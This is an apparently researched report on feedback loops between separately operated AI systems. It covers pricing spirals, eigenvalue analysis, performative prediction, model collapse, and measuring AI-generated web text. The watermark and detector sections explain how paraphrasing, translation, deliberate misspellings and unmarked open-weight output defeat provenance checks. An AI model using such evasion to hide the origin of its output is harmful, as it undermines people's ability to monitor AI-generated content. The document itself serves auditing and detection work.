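# Detecting feedback loops between AI systems that audits of single systems miss

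## What a feedback loop between AI systems is and why an audit of one system misses it

AI systems run by different organisations can influence one another even if the organisations have no contract or direct technical connection. For example, a pricing program reads a rival's price and changes its own, and the rival's program responds to the change. Or a language model trains on web pages that another language model wrote. Systems form a feedback loop when one system's output affects the others and later returns as part of its own input. Many loops are harmless, and some are useful because they correct errors. A loop becomes a problem when a small disturbance, such as a slightly wrong price or an invented fact, grows with each pass through the loop.

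*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, limits the word *agent* to language models that run in a cycle of planning, acting and observing the result. In the study of feedback loops, *agent* has to mean any deployed AI system that predicts, recommends, writes, prices or acts, because even a one-line pricing rule can complete a loop just as a language model can.

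A cross-agent feedback loop is a closed path of influence through at least two agents, so that an agent's output later changes its own input or training data. In an interaction graph, agents and data sources are points, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first influences the second. A loop is any route along the arrows that passes through two or more agents and ends where it began. Even strong one-way influence is not a loop, and neither is agreement between agents. Reid and colleagues cite work by Kim and co-workers on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Overlapping training data could produce that agreement without either model's output reaching the other.

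A single-system audit tests one agent with the other agents absent or frozen. Benchmark questions and trial runs on last year's data are both examples. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes offline testing before deployment as the dominant practice in machine learning.

### Three channels of influence

Influence travels between agents through training data, through material that an agent reads while it runs, and through a shared environment.

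Training data is the slow channel through which AI systems influence each other. Text from developer A's model is published online, a crawler collects it, and developer B trains a model on the collection months later. The influence is then in the parameters of B's model, and no log entry records it. The loop closes when text from B's model ends up in A's next training set.

Feedback is faster through material that agents read at run time. For example, an assistant may search the web, retrieve a page that another assistant wrote an hour earlier, and repeat its contents in a new page. Agents can also have more direct links, and Reid and colleagues list structured calls from one program to another, messages in plain language, and files that several agents read and write. Their consultations with industry in mid-2026 suggested that companies rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. Agents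 still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A company may also design a customer-service agent for human customers and find that some customers send agents instead, in which case the system includes agents that the company neither chose nor controls.

Agents that share an environment can affect each other without exchanging messages. They act on the same market, road network or power grid, and each responds to conditions that the others helped to produce. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) call this indirect interaction in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin. Interaction through a shared environment overlaps with run-time reading, since a price on a public web page is part of a market and programs also read it.

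Even one agent is hard to test when its environment responds to what it does. A research field studies this problem under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the distribution of the data it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation system that names the fastest road after a concert. Many drivers take that road, and it clogs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that a hospital forecast can make its predicted outcome more or less likely. Doctors may withdraw treatment because a forecast says a patient will probably die, after which the patient dies. But a forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return.

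The formal version replaces the usual fixed data distribution with a function D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], is its expected loss after deployment, where the data z come from D(θ) and the loss ℓ penalizes wrong predictions. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from deploying it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A stable model need not be optimal, but an audit can miss the difference. An operator who retrains repeatedly may settle on a stable model, and an auditor who then tests it on fresh data from the field will find that no alternative has a lower loss, because the deployed model shaped the data used to compare them. With two operators, the distribution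 depends on both sets of parameters, so the data that one operator collects can shift whenever the other retrains.

Model collapse occurs through the training-data channel. It is a loss of accuracy or diversity in successive generations of models trained on model-generated data. Papers differ on which loss they mean, so a claim about collapse is hard to interpret without a definition. Darius and colleagues compare two arrangements. In one, people correct false statements in web content before the next models train on it, and quality holds. In the other, crawlers collect whatever they find, new models train on the errors of old ones and add their own, and both the web and the models get worse. Darius and colleagues present this decline as something experts expect and do not measure it. They explain how the loop would work, but not whether it is happening now or how fast.

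### The book about flies

The clearest worked case involves no machine learning. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 classic of developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes checking the page daily and working out both sellers' pricing rules from the prices alone. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

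The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by nearly 27%, which doubled them roughly every three days. On his second day of watching, Eisen saw the more expensive copy reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate would bring it to about $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 that he reports for April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. By April 23 the price was climbing again, and Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found it at $237.19. No whole number of rounds at the old factors leads from $106.23 to that figure, so one of the sellers may have changed something.

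Each rule has a sensible purpose. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut the other sellers slightly. Bordeebook's markup is odder. Eisen guesses that the seller probably did not own the book, relied on its long record of good ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover the cost of buying someone else's copy. Suppose an auditor tests each rule separately against a rival price of $40. Profnath's rule returns $39.93 and bordeebook's returns $50.82. Repeating the test a hundred times gives the same two prices, so the auditor sees no escalation.

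Prices climb only when the product of the two factors is greater than 1. Engineers call this product the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows on one trip round the loop. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% makes prices rise indefinitely, and any smaller one lets them fall. Neither program therefore contains a number that is wrong on its own. With more agents, or with delays between them, the arithmetic gets harder, but the fault can still lie in the combination.

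### What an audit holds fixed

Auditors choose inputs in advance to make results repeatable. This breaks the feedback loop, because the agent's output goes into a results file instead of affecting the world and changing the next input, as it does in use. Adding test cases does not restore the loop, because every case still starts from an input that the agent had no part in producing. A week of testing will also miss a loop that needs a training cycle to close. Fybish and Susnjak, drawing on work by Khritankov, note that the effects of a feedback loop may become observable only after a model has been in use for a while.

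An operator's logs stop at the same boundary. They can record the system's inputs and outputs, but not who read the output, which other developer trained on it, or why the next input looks as it does. Profnath's log would have shown bordeebook's price rising by 27% a day without showing that profnath's own price was the cause, and bordeebook's log would have had the same gap about profnath's price. Eisen could identify the loop because both prices were public, the pricing factors stayed constant to several digits, and there were only two sellers. Amazon presumably had both price histories too, so the whole record existed in one place and someone only had to look at it. That makes the book an easier case than loops that run through private messages or training sets, which leave no such record for an outsider to find.

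*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that safety evaluations should account for *cascades*, the cumulative effects of components that feed into one another. A component may be a model, a safety filter, a retrieval database or a user's stored preferences. Different parties control different components, and each typically sees only its own. In the paper's example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a response fit for a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress.

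Auditors who check those components one by one may find that each did its job. Neumann and Singh concede that an audit of the whole application may well reveal the odd result, but the auditors often can't tell that an interaction caused it, or which interaction. Their position paper reasons from a short survey of auditing practice and an invented example, and does not estimate how often real audits miss real failures. It also deals mostly with components in the supply chain of one product, where the seller can commission a wider audit. When the systems belong to independent operators, nobody is in that position, so the argument probably applies with more force.

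Darius and colleagues start from the harms. They identify 17 risks in seven categories, drawing on published studies and two scenarios of their own, an electricity grid and a welfare system. In several of these risks, feedback reinforces a change and nothing counteracts it. In herding, an optimistic forecast for renewable energy leads trading programs to buy, which raises the price. Trend-following programs then buy because the price rose, and the trade press reports the rise, which provides the next signal to buy. They cite the 2010 stock-market flash crash as an example of how such a rise can end. In tacit collusion, pricing programs adapt to one another. When a rival matches a price increase, the increase is profitable, so prices rise without any agreement between the firms.

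Feedback loops can also pass on errors instead of prices. In what the study calls strong coupling, agents rely so closely on one another's output that one agent's mistake spreads to the rest. In the welfare scenario, one office's agent wrongly labels a claimant high-risk, other agents treat the label as evidence, and their agreement makes the original mistake look confirmed.

One entry in the catalogue is the audit gap itself, where agents that are safe individually can make up an unsafe system. The study cites experiments by Erisken and co-workers, who found that they could not predict the behaviour of a group of language models from a linear combination of the models' separate results. Much of the rest of the catalogue is foresight. The grid scenario assumes capable AI agents at every level of the network, some for trading and others for tasks such as forecasting or managing congestion,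 and works out what could follow. An investigator can learn from it what shapes to look for in an interaction graph, but not how common they are. The study also acknowledges that a graph's shape indicates what form of effect to expect, but that the effect itself can't be predicted from structure alone.

### Widening the audit

An auditor can vary the environment, include other agents in the test and keep testing after release. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for much of this. They would treat auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor continuously monitors a deployed system for violations of stated constraints and makes the uncertainty explicit. Their list of things to audit follows six categories from NIST, the US standards institute, and extends beyond the model to infrastructure, to how people act on the model's output, and to large-scale effects across populations and institutions.

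A wider audit would have caught the fly book's rising price in an afternoon. The auditor would have replaced the fixed rival price with a rival that adds 27% to the tested system's price, run ten rounds, and seen the price climb. An alarm set at some absurd price would have caught the problem in use, but Eisen remarks that neither algorithm had a sanity check on its prices. When a loop is short and fast and runs through agents that the auditor knows about, a single-system audit misses it largely because someone chose to test one system alone.

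To include a rival's agent in a test, an auditor must know that it exists and have a reasonably accurate copy of how it responds, and that copy becomes outdated when the rival updates the agent. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible, because twenty other agents, each present or absent, make more than a million combinations before anyone varies their settings. For training-data loops, a full test would require training successive generations of several companies' models.

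Monitoring after release avoids the guesswork, because the data already reflects how the real agents behave. But it detects a change without identifying the cause. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts in data that a deployed model causes from shifts that come from outside, such as an ageing population. A monitor on one system's error rate would register both in the same way. An operator whose own system's output started the shift may mistake it for an outside change and retrain the system to fit it, which reinforces the loop.

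An alarm also depends on someone having written down a constraint, and people looking at the same data can disagree about which constraint is right. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false-positive rates and concluded that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups.

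Limited access also restricts what an audit can find. Company teams can inspect their own models, outside researchers mostly see inputs and outputs, and regulators have access somewhere in between or, at best, equal to the company's own. Vadlamani and colleagues are confident in wider audits but accept that no single actor has complete visibility. A regulator with full access to one company's system would still see only half of a loop between two companies.

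## When coupled systems amplify a disturbance

Each bookseller's pricing rule used only the rival's latest price, so multiplying two factors gave the loop gain. Most agents also respond to their own past. A forecaster retrains partly on last month's data, and a pricing program may move only part of the way to its target, so some of an error survives into the next round whatever the other agents do. A monitor that leaves this memory out of its calculation can classify a dangerous loop as safe.

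### Two agents and four numbers

Let x₁(t) and x₂(t) be the distances of two agents' outputs from their normal values in round t. Suppose each agent carries half of its own deviation into the next round and picks up 0.6 of the other's:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 0.6 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.6 x₁(t) + 0.5 x₂(t)

In matrix form, the system is x(t+1) = A x(t), where A holds the four numbers. An auditor who freezes agent 2 at its normal value sets x₂ to zero. A deviation of 1 in agent 1 then shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the next three steps, and the agent passes the audit.

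Now both agents run, and we again push agent 1 off by 1. After one round agent 1 is off by 0.5 and agent 2 by 0.6, a total of 1.1. After two rounds they are off by 0.61 and 0.60, a total of 1.21. The total grows by 10% a round and reaches about 2.6 after ten rounds. Agent 1's own record is misleading because its deviation halves at first, exactly as in the audit, then grows slowly and passes its original size only in round eight.

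The factor 1.1 is an eigenvalue of A. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular pattern of deviations without changing its shape. This matrix has two such patterns. When both agents are off by the same amount in the same direction, each deviation is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 every round. When they are off by the same amount in opposite directions, the factor is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the deviations almost vanish in one round. Every disturbance is a mix of the two patterns, and after a few rounds only the growing one is left. A disturbance can grow without limit in a linear system if any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in magnitude.

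The loop gain here depends on each agent's memory as well as on the links between the agents. A trip from agent 1 to agent 2 and back multiplies a deviation by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so an investigator who multiplied only the two links, as one can for the booksellers, would wrongly conclude that disturbances die out. But each agent also keeps half of its own deviation at each step, so a steady push of 1 builds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. For a lasting disturbance, each link therefore counts as 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the whole trip as 1.44, which is above 1. More generally, if two agents have effects a and d on themselves, both between 0 and 1, and positive effects b and c on each other, disturbances grow when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d). In this example, bc is 0.36 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.25.

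If b or c is zero, there is no loop and no deviation grows forever. A few rounds of growth don't prove that a loop exists, because a strong one-way link can also cause a surge. With an effect of 6 in one direction and none in the other, a deviation of 1 in the source causes a deviation of 6 in the receiver, which lasts two rounds and then fades.

Whether a loop amplifies a disturbance also depends on the signs and delays of its effects. Suppose agent 2 has an effect of 0.6 on agent 1, and agent 1 has an effect of −0.6 on agent 2. The deviations swing back and forth and shrink by about 22% a round, as in a self-correcting loop. If each cross-effect takes three rounds to arrive instead of one, the swings grow by about 1% a round because the correction comes too late. In the loop where both effects are positive, the same delay only slows the growth, from 10% a round to just under 5%.

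The matrix describes small deviations around a normal operating point. Its entries are slopes, which can change once the system moves away from that point. A budget, a price cap or a person who notices the growth eventually limits it. Retraining can also change the entries. Some agents respond in jumps, which no slope can describe. For example, a program that acts only when a score crosses a cutoff does not respond to most disturbances and overreacts to a few.

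### Learners that change one another's data

Performative prediction drops the fixed slopes and lets the agents learn. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends D(θ) to several learners by giving each learner i a distribution map Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ), which depends on the parameters that all n learners deploy. Its first example is a set of navigation apps whose forecasts jointly shape the travel times that every app records. A group of models is performatively stable if no operator can lower its loss on the resulting data by retraining only its own model. Narang and colleagues assume that every learner knows the others' parameters, reasoning that decisions the public can react to are already public, but rival companies seldom publish their models' parameters.

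Retraining a single learner is guaranteed to settle down if ρ = εβ/γ < 1, a standard condition restated in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026). The sensitivity ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The ratio β/γ limits how far the next model moves in response to that shift, where β measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change and γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Their product, ρ, is an upper bound on the loop gain of retraining. For several learners, earlier work required the square root of the sum of the squared ρᵢ to be below 1. Three learners with ρ = 0.5 each meet this condition, at 0.87, but adding a fourth raises the figure to exactly 1, which fails it. A group that fails the condition may still be stable, but this is no longer guaranteed, and each new learner makes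 the condition harder to meet.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, describe a group of agents that fails to settle. All the agents predict the same outcome, as hedge funds might predict a price, and the outcome moves against their predictions. Agent i has an influence λᵢ, which for a fund could be its capital. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, with weights θ⁰ − Σλᵢθⁱ. Here θ⁰ holds the weights that would apply if nobody made predictions, and θⁱ holds the weights agent i uses to predict. Each agent's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In every round, an agent multiplies each weight by exp(−ηg), where g is the slope of its error with respect to that weight and η is its learning rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

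If the total influence L = Σλᵢ is fixed and the learning rates are small enough, then under some technical conditions the agents converge on the stable point, which is also optimal in this model. Piliouras and Yu prove for two features that if the learning rate is fixed instead, the dynamics become chaotic once L exceeds a threshold L*. Formally, this means that the system has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. Because L is a sum, new agents can push it over the threshold however cautious each of them is.

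Piliouras and Yu's simulated example uses independent features with variances of 3 and 7. All agents start from the same model, so a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole group. The stable value of p is 0.7. Near that value, each update multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). With η = 0.05, this factor reaches −1 when L is about 8.5. At higher values of L, each update near 0.7 overshoots it by more than the last. At L = 14, the factor is −2.15 and the simulation is chaotic. It remains chaotic when the agents estimate the slope from noisy samples.

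If L = 14 is split equally among ten agents and nine of them are frozen at 0.7, the tenth responds only to its own influence of 1.4, and the factor becomes 1 − 0.21 × 2.4, or about 0.5. An audit of that agent alone would measure a disturbance that roughly halves every round, although a disturbance shared by all ten would more than double. This model was built for a different purpose, but it shows the same contrast as the two-agent matrix.

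Piliouras and Yu say their example covers only a small part of the subject. Their proof of chaos assumes that all agents start with the same model and use the same learning rate, so it gives little indication of how common chaos would be among agents that differ. Their model also leaves out cases where features change in response to predictions, such as when loan applicants change their profiles to suit a bank.

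### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo's own result holds however strongly the learners influence the data. It uses regret, which is a learner's total loss over a run minus the loss that the best single fixed model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this gap, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero. If every learner uses such an algorithm on its own data, a random mixture can be formed by picking one past round at random and redeploying all the models from that round. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is performatively stable, up to an error no larger than the highest regret per round among the learners, regardless of how many learners there are.

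In one of Farina and Perdomo's examples, the outcome is 1 if the deployed parameter is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No single stable model exists in this case. A learner that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever, but one that retrains on all outcomes so far moves ever closer to 0.5, and the mixture of its models is stable. Such jumps in the outcome also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and their real chance jumps at that cutoff.

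They present the theorem as an explanation of why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback, but that claim holds only for averages over a run. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the latest model is stable or that the models stop swinging. In Piliouras and Yu's chaotic example, p must average 0.7 over a long run because each round changes the log-odds of p in proportion to its distance from 0.7, and the log-odds stay within bounds. A monitor that compared only monthly averages could report a calm market while the agents swung wildly every day.

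The mixture is also over joint rounds, so to deploy it, independent operators would all have to draw the same past round, and competitors have no obvious way to arrange that. A stable solution can also be a bad one. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with cases where the stable solution has the highest performative risk of all. The learning guarantees they use in the theorem apply to convex losses, which have a single valley, but the losses of large neural networks aren't convex.

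### Generative models as a graph

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) study the training-data channel in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* They compare a model's error with the error it would have if the same method had trained it on the same amount of natural data. They define collapse as the case where the ratio of the first error to the second has no upper bound as training rounds continue.

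Each arrow in the interaction graph runs from a source to a model that trains on its output, so a model that trains on its own output has an arrow to itself. A stable source has no incoming arrows. It can be natural data or a model that never updates. This definition is broader than the usual idea of fresh data, since a frozen model's output is synthetic and somewhat wrong, but its error stays the same from round to round.

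A model is *cut off* if it learns from at least one model, possibly itself, and no path reaches it from any stable source. A learning model collapses if and only if it is cut off or a path reaches it from a cut-off model. One of the graphs that Wu and colleagues tested shows both cases, with S as natural data and A to D as models.

| Model | Trains on | Path from S | Cut-off model upstream | Outcome |
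|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | yes | none | no collapse |
| B | C | no | C | collapse |
| C | B | no | B | collapse |
| D | A and B | yes | B and C | collapse |

D is the case that a single-system audit would misjudge. Half of its training data comes from A, which learned from natural data, but D still collapses because B's error keeps growing. Adding an arrow from S to B would keep B, C and D from collapsing.

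Wu and colleagues ran this graph for 50 rounds with 1,000 samples per arrow, in three kinds of regression, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. A's ratio stayed bounded, while the ratios of B, C and D rose roughly linearly, with D's rising more slowly. The growth was linear, unlike the 10% a round in the two-agent matrix, because a new model's parameters are approximately a weighted average of its suppliers' parameters, with weights that add up to 1. The largest eigenvalue between B and C is therefore exactly 1, so old errors neither grow nor fade, and this kind of collapse comes from new sampling errors accumulating each round. A path from natural data pushes the eigenvalue below 1, so old errors fade.

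The theorem holds however small the share of fresh data is, provided that it stays above some fixed fraction, but the error grows as the share shrinks. If one model draws a share p of each round's data from nature and the rest from its own previous version, the long-run ratio of its error to the benchmark is 1/(1 − (1 − p)²) under Wu and colleagues' equations. With 10% fresh data the error settles at about 5 times the benchmark, and with 1% at about 50 times. Neither model has collapsed by their definition, though most users of the second would say that it had.

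A second experiment tested the effect of adding one arrow to a graph. In the first graph, model 1 was frozen, models 2 to 5 learned from it directly and from one another, and model 3 also received natural data. All the ratios stayed below 5. Wu and colleagues then added an arrow from model 2 to model 1, so that model 1 began to retrain on the output of a model that had learned from it. All five models collapsed, and after 50 rounds the worst ratio was above 80, although model 3 still received its natural data.

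They repeated this comparison with image generators trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones. Relative to the benchmark, this distance levelled off in the first graph and kept rising in the second. The agreement with the theorem is encouraging because the theorem doesn't cover image generators or this measure. However, the models were small, and none of the experiments used a language model.

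### Models that learn from a shared pool

Wu and colleagues' graphs are selective, whereas web crawlers mostly take whatever they find. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) model this unselective collection in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*. In their model, several companies start with real data, some of it shared and public, the rest private. In each round, all the companies' models add their output to one pool, and every company retrains on a mix of its original data and the pool. Vu and colleagues analyse a linear version mathematically and run experiments with language models.

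The results show both benefit and harm. A model can learn concepts missing from its original data, because another company's private data reaches it through the output of that company's model. The models also become more alike on the tasks they share. Collapse is not inevitable, which fits the graph condition, since every company keeps its real data and none is cut off. But a monitor that tracked only each model's accuracy would record the gains and miss the convergence, which matters because similar models are likely to make the same mistakes.

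Feedback loops can also form between models that produce different media. An image generator draws pictures, a language model writes captions for them, and the next versions of both train on the pairs. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, say that bias in such systems can spread from one medium to the other and cause collapse. They also cite work in which spending more computation on generating the data (a larger decoding budget) reduced the problem. The review summarizes other researchers' experiments and provides less evidence than the results for graphs of regression models.

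### The objection that real data accumulates

Critics of the collapse literature say its worst results depend on an unrealistic step. In the early experiments, each new model trained only on the previous model's output. Vu and colleagues call this the *replace* scenario and agree that it is interesting but impractical. In the *accumulate* scenario, developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it, and several studies find that the error then stays bounded. A third scenario, *accumulate and subsample*, which Vu and colleagues consider the most realistic, keeps the size of the training set fixed by sampling from all the data collected so far.

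The simplest linear case shows why keeping the data helps so much. Suppose the first model, trained on one batch of real data, has an error of 1. If every later model trains only on one new batch generated by the model before it, each round adds 1 to the error, so the error after t rounds is t. If every batch instead stays in the training set, the batch added in round k makes up 1/k of the data and adds 1/k² to the error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Vu and colleagues cite a claim that the same bound holds for models in general.

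How reassuring this result is depends on the comparison. The error stays within 1.64 times that of the *first* model, which should comfort anyone who fears that models will become useless. But a model trained on t batches of real data would have only 1/t of the first model's error, so the model trained on accumulated data falls further behind it in every round and gets almost none of the benefit expected from the extra data. Part of the dispute is therefore about what *collapse* should mean. Xie and Hu's review contains both sides, reporting that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that accumulating real data mitigates it.

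Vu and colleagues found published evidence that later versions of the Llama, GPT and Phi families reused earlier datasets and added new web content. Documents published after 2023 lack this detail, so the objection's premise that developers keep their real data is plausible for current models but hard to check from outside.

The objection seems right about the dramatic version of collapse for a single developer with a good archive, but it is weaker for loops between developers. D in the table receives data grounded in nature every round and still fails, so an archive protects a model only if no upstream supplier is cut off from nature. Archives also become outdated. The proofs assume that every model is learning one fixed distribution, but real models have to learn about new events and prices, which requires new data that other models have not shaped. An archive also doesn't help with loops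 that run through markets or search results without retraining.

### What a monitor has to estimate

Investigators need to know which links exist before they can compute an eigenvalue. Twenty agents have 380 possible one-way links, and missing just one can reverse the conclusion. If investigators find only the link from agent 1 to agent 2 in the two-agent system, they will compute a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, which makes the system look as safe as each agent does alone.

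Investigators need to estimate the strength of each link with a margin of error. If the cross-effects in the two-agent matrix are 0.45 instead of 0.6, the largest eigenvalue is 0.95 and disturbances fade. If they are 0.55, it is 1.05 and disturbances double in about 14 rounds. An estimate of 0.5, give or take 10%, covers both cases, so investigators may also need indirect signs, such as slower recovery from small shocks. They also have to estimate each agent's memory, since the cross-effects alone gave a misleadingly low 0.36.

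The delay in each round of a loop determines how long someone has to watch to see a disturbance grow. A disturbance that grows 10% per round doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes about a working day for programs that reprice every hour, but about seven years for models that retrain once a year, which is longer than most audits or research grants last. In a loop with an opposing link, a wrong estimate of the delay can also lead an observer to mistake growing swings for fading ones.

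For generative models, the monitor needs to know how much fresh data each model receives per round and whether any model upstream is cut off from fresh data. A developer can estimate how much fresh data its own model receives if it can tell natural from generated material in its training set, which depends on how much AI output has entered the shared data. To find out whether a model upstream is cut off, the developer must also know who supplies its suppliers. D's developer could label every item in its training set correctly and still not know that B and C train only on each other.

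## Measuring how much AI-generated material enters shared data

A company can mark content as AI-generated when its system produces it, or someone else can later use a detector to judge where the content came from. Marks are more reliable, but they exist only where a company added them and nobody removed them. Detectors work on any text, but they sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing, or the reverse. Almost everything known about the amount of AI text on the web comes from detectors, so the accuracy of those estimates depends heavily on how often detectors are wrong.

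### Marks made at generation

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A program that follows the standard attaches a record to a file that names the tool that made the file and lists later edits. The program also computes a hash, a short code that changes whenever the content changes, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with free software. But the record is separate from the content and can be lost. Screenshots don't include it, many platforms strip metadata from uploads, and copying a paragraph copies only the words. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person made the file.

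A watermark is embedded in the content itself. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, and its text version influences how a language model picks among likely next words. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, distinguish text watermarks that distort the model's word probabilities from those that use a pseudorandom generator.

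A simple watermarking scheme that distorts probabilities uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then makes the model more likely to choose words from one half. In 200 words of human text, about 100 fall in the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text might have 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations higher and practically never happens by chance. If someone rewrites the text until only 120 favoured words remain, it is harder to distinguish from human writing. Roughly one human text in 350 scores that high, so a crawler that checked a billion human-written pages at that cutoff would wrongly flag nearly three million. Longer texts give a clearer signal, but translation usually destroys it. Quotations and sums leave the model too little choice of words to carry a watermark.

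Only someone with the key can test for a watermark. Google can check a page for its own watermark, but a rival's crawler can't without Google's help. A company that published its key would make the watermark easy to forge or remove. An operator can also store all of its model's output and search the archive for matches later. Dingfelder and Riess group this method with watermarks because both need access to the process that generates the text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has that access and can leave the watermark out.

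### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems reaching the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply immediately, while those already on the market have until 2 December 2026. According to another firm, Reed Smith, the later deadline comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. A model released in spring 2026 can therefore still lawfully produce unmarked text in October 2026.

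Companies don't have to mark older content, although the law firm Cobalt notes that the European Commission recommends it where technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a voluntary code of practice asks for several layers of marking, which makes sense because copying removes metadata and rewriting damages watermarks. The Commission published guidelines on the marking duty on 20 July, but the accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026) said they would apply only once formally adopted in all EU languages.

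The duty to mark AI-generated material should eventually make new material easier to measure. It won't help measure the pages that AI systems wrote between late 2022 and the summer of 2026. A count of marked pages will also always be a minimum, because it leaves out paraphrased text and text from open-weight models with the marking switched off.

### Detectors applied afterwards

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others, called zero-shot detectors, measure a general property of the text and need no examples from a particular generator. One of these, Binoculars, uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Machine text is usually less surprising than human text, but an unusual prompt can make it more surprising. Binoculars therefore divides the perplexity by a measure of how surprising one language model's predictions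 are to another.

Investigators can use either type of detector without cooperation from the company that generated the text, which is a large advantage when several operators are involved. Dingfelder and Riess consider these detectors less reliable than watermarks. Paraphrasing weakens the detectors, especially when repeated. Deliberate spelling errors, translation into another language and back, and mixing human and machine sentences also weaken them.

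Published accuracy figures for detectors can also be too high. Dingfelder and Riess found simple giveaways in 98.5% of the Claude-instant texts in DetectRL, a popular benchmark with texts from four language models. Most began with a phrase such as "Here is". A detector trained on such data learns to rely on the phrase. Most people presumably delete the opening line before publishing AI text, so the detector will do worse on the web than on the benchmark.

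### From flags to a true share

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of AI text in a collection, then

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

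A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5% of pages even if people had written all of them. If it flags 6% of pages, the true AI-generated share is therefore only about 1.2%, and the raw figure is about five times too high. If it flags 30%, the true share is about 29%, and the raw figure is almost right because the AI pages it misses nearly cancel out its false alarms.

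Errors in the detector's specificity matter most when AI text is rare. With 6% of texts flagged, lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.94 cuts the estimated share of AI text to zero. With 30% flagged, the same change hardly matters, but lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 raises the estimate to 38%. Investigators therefore mainly need good samples of human writing while AI text is rare, and also need good samples of machine writing as it becomes more common.

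### A quarter of the crawled web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough measurement so far. The researchers analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web that developers filter to make training data. The pages came from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text. The researchers divided websites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. They included every site in the small top tier, sampled sites from the other five, and weighted the results to match the whole archive.

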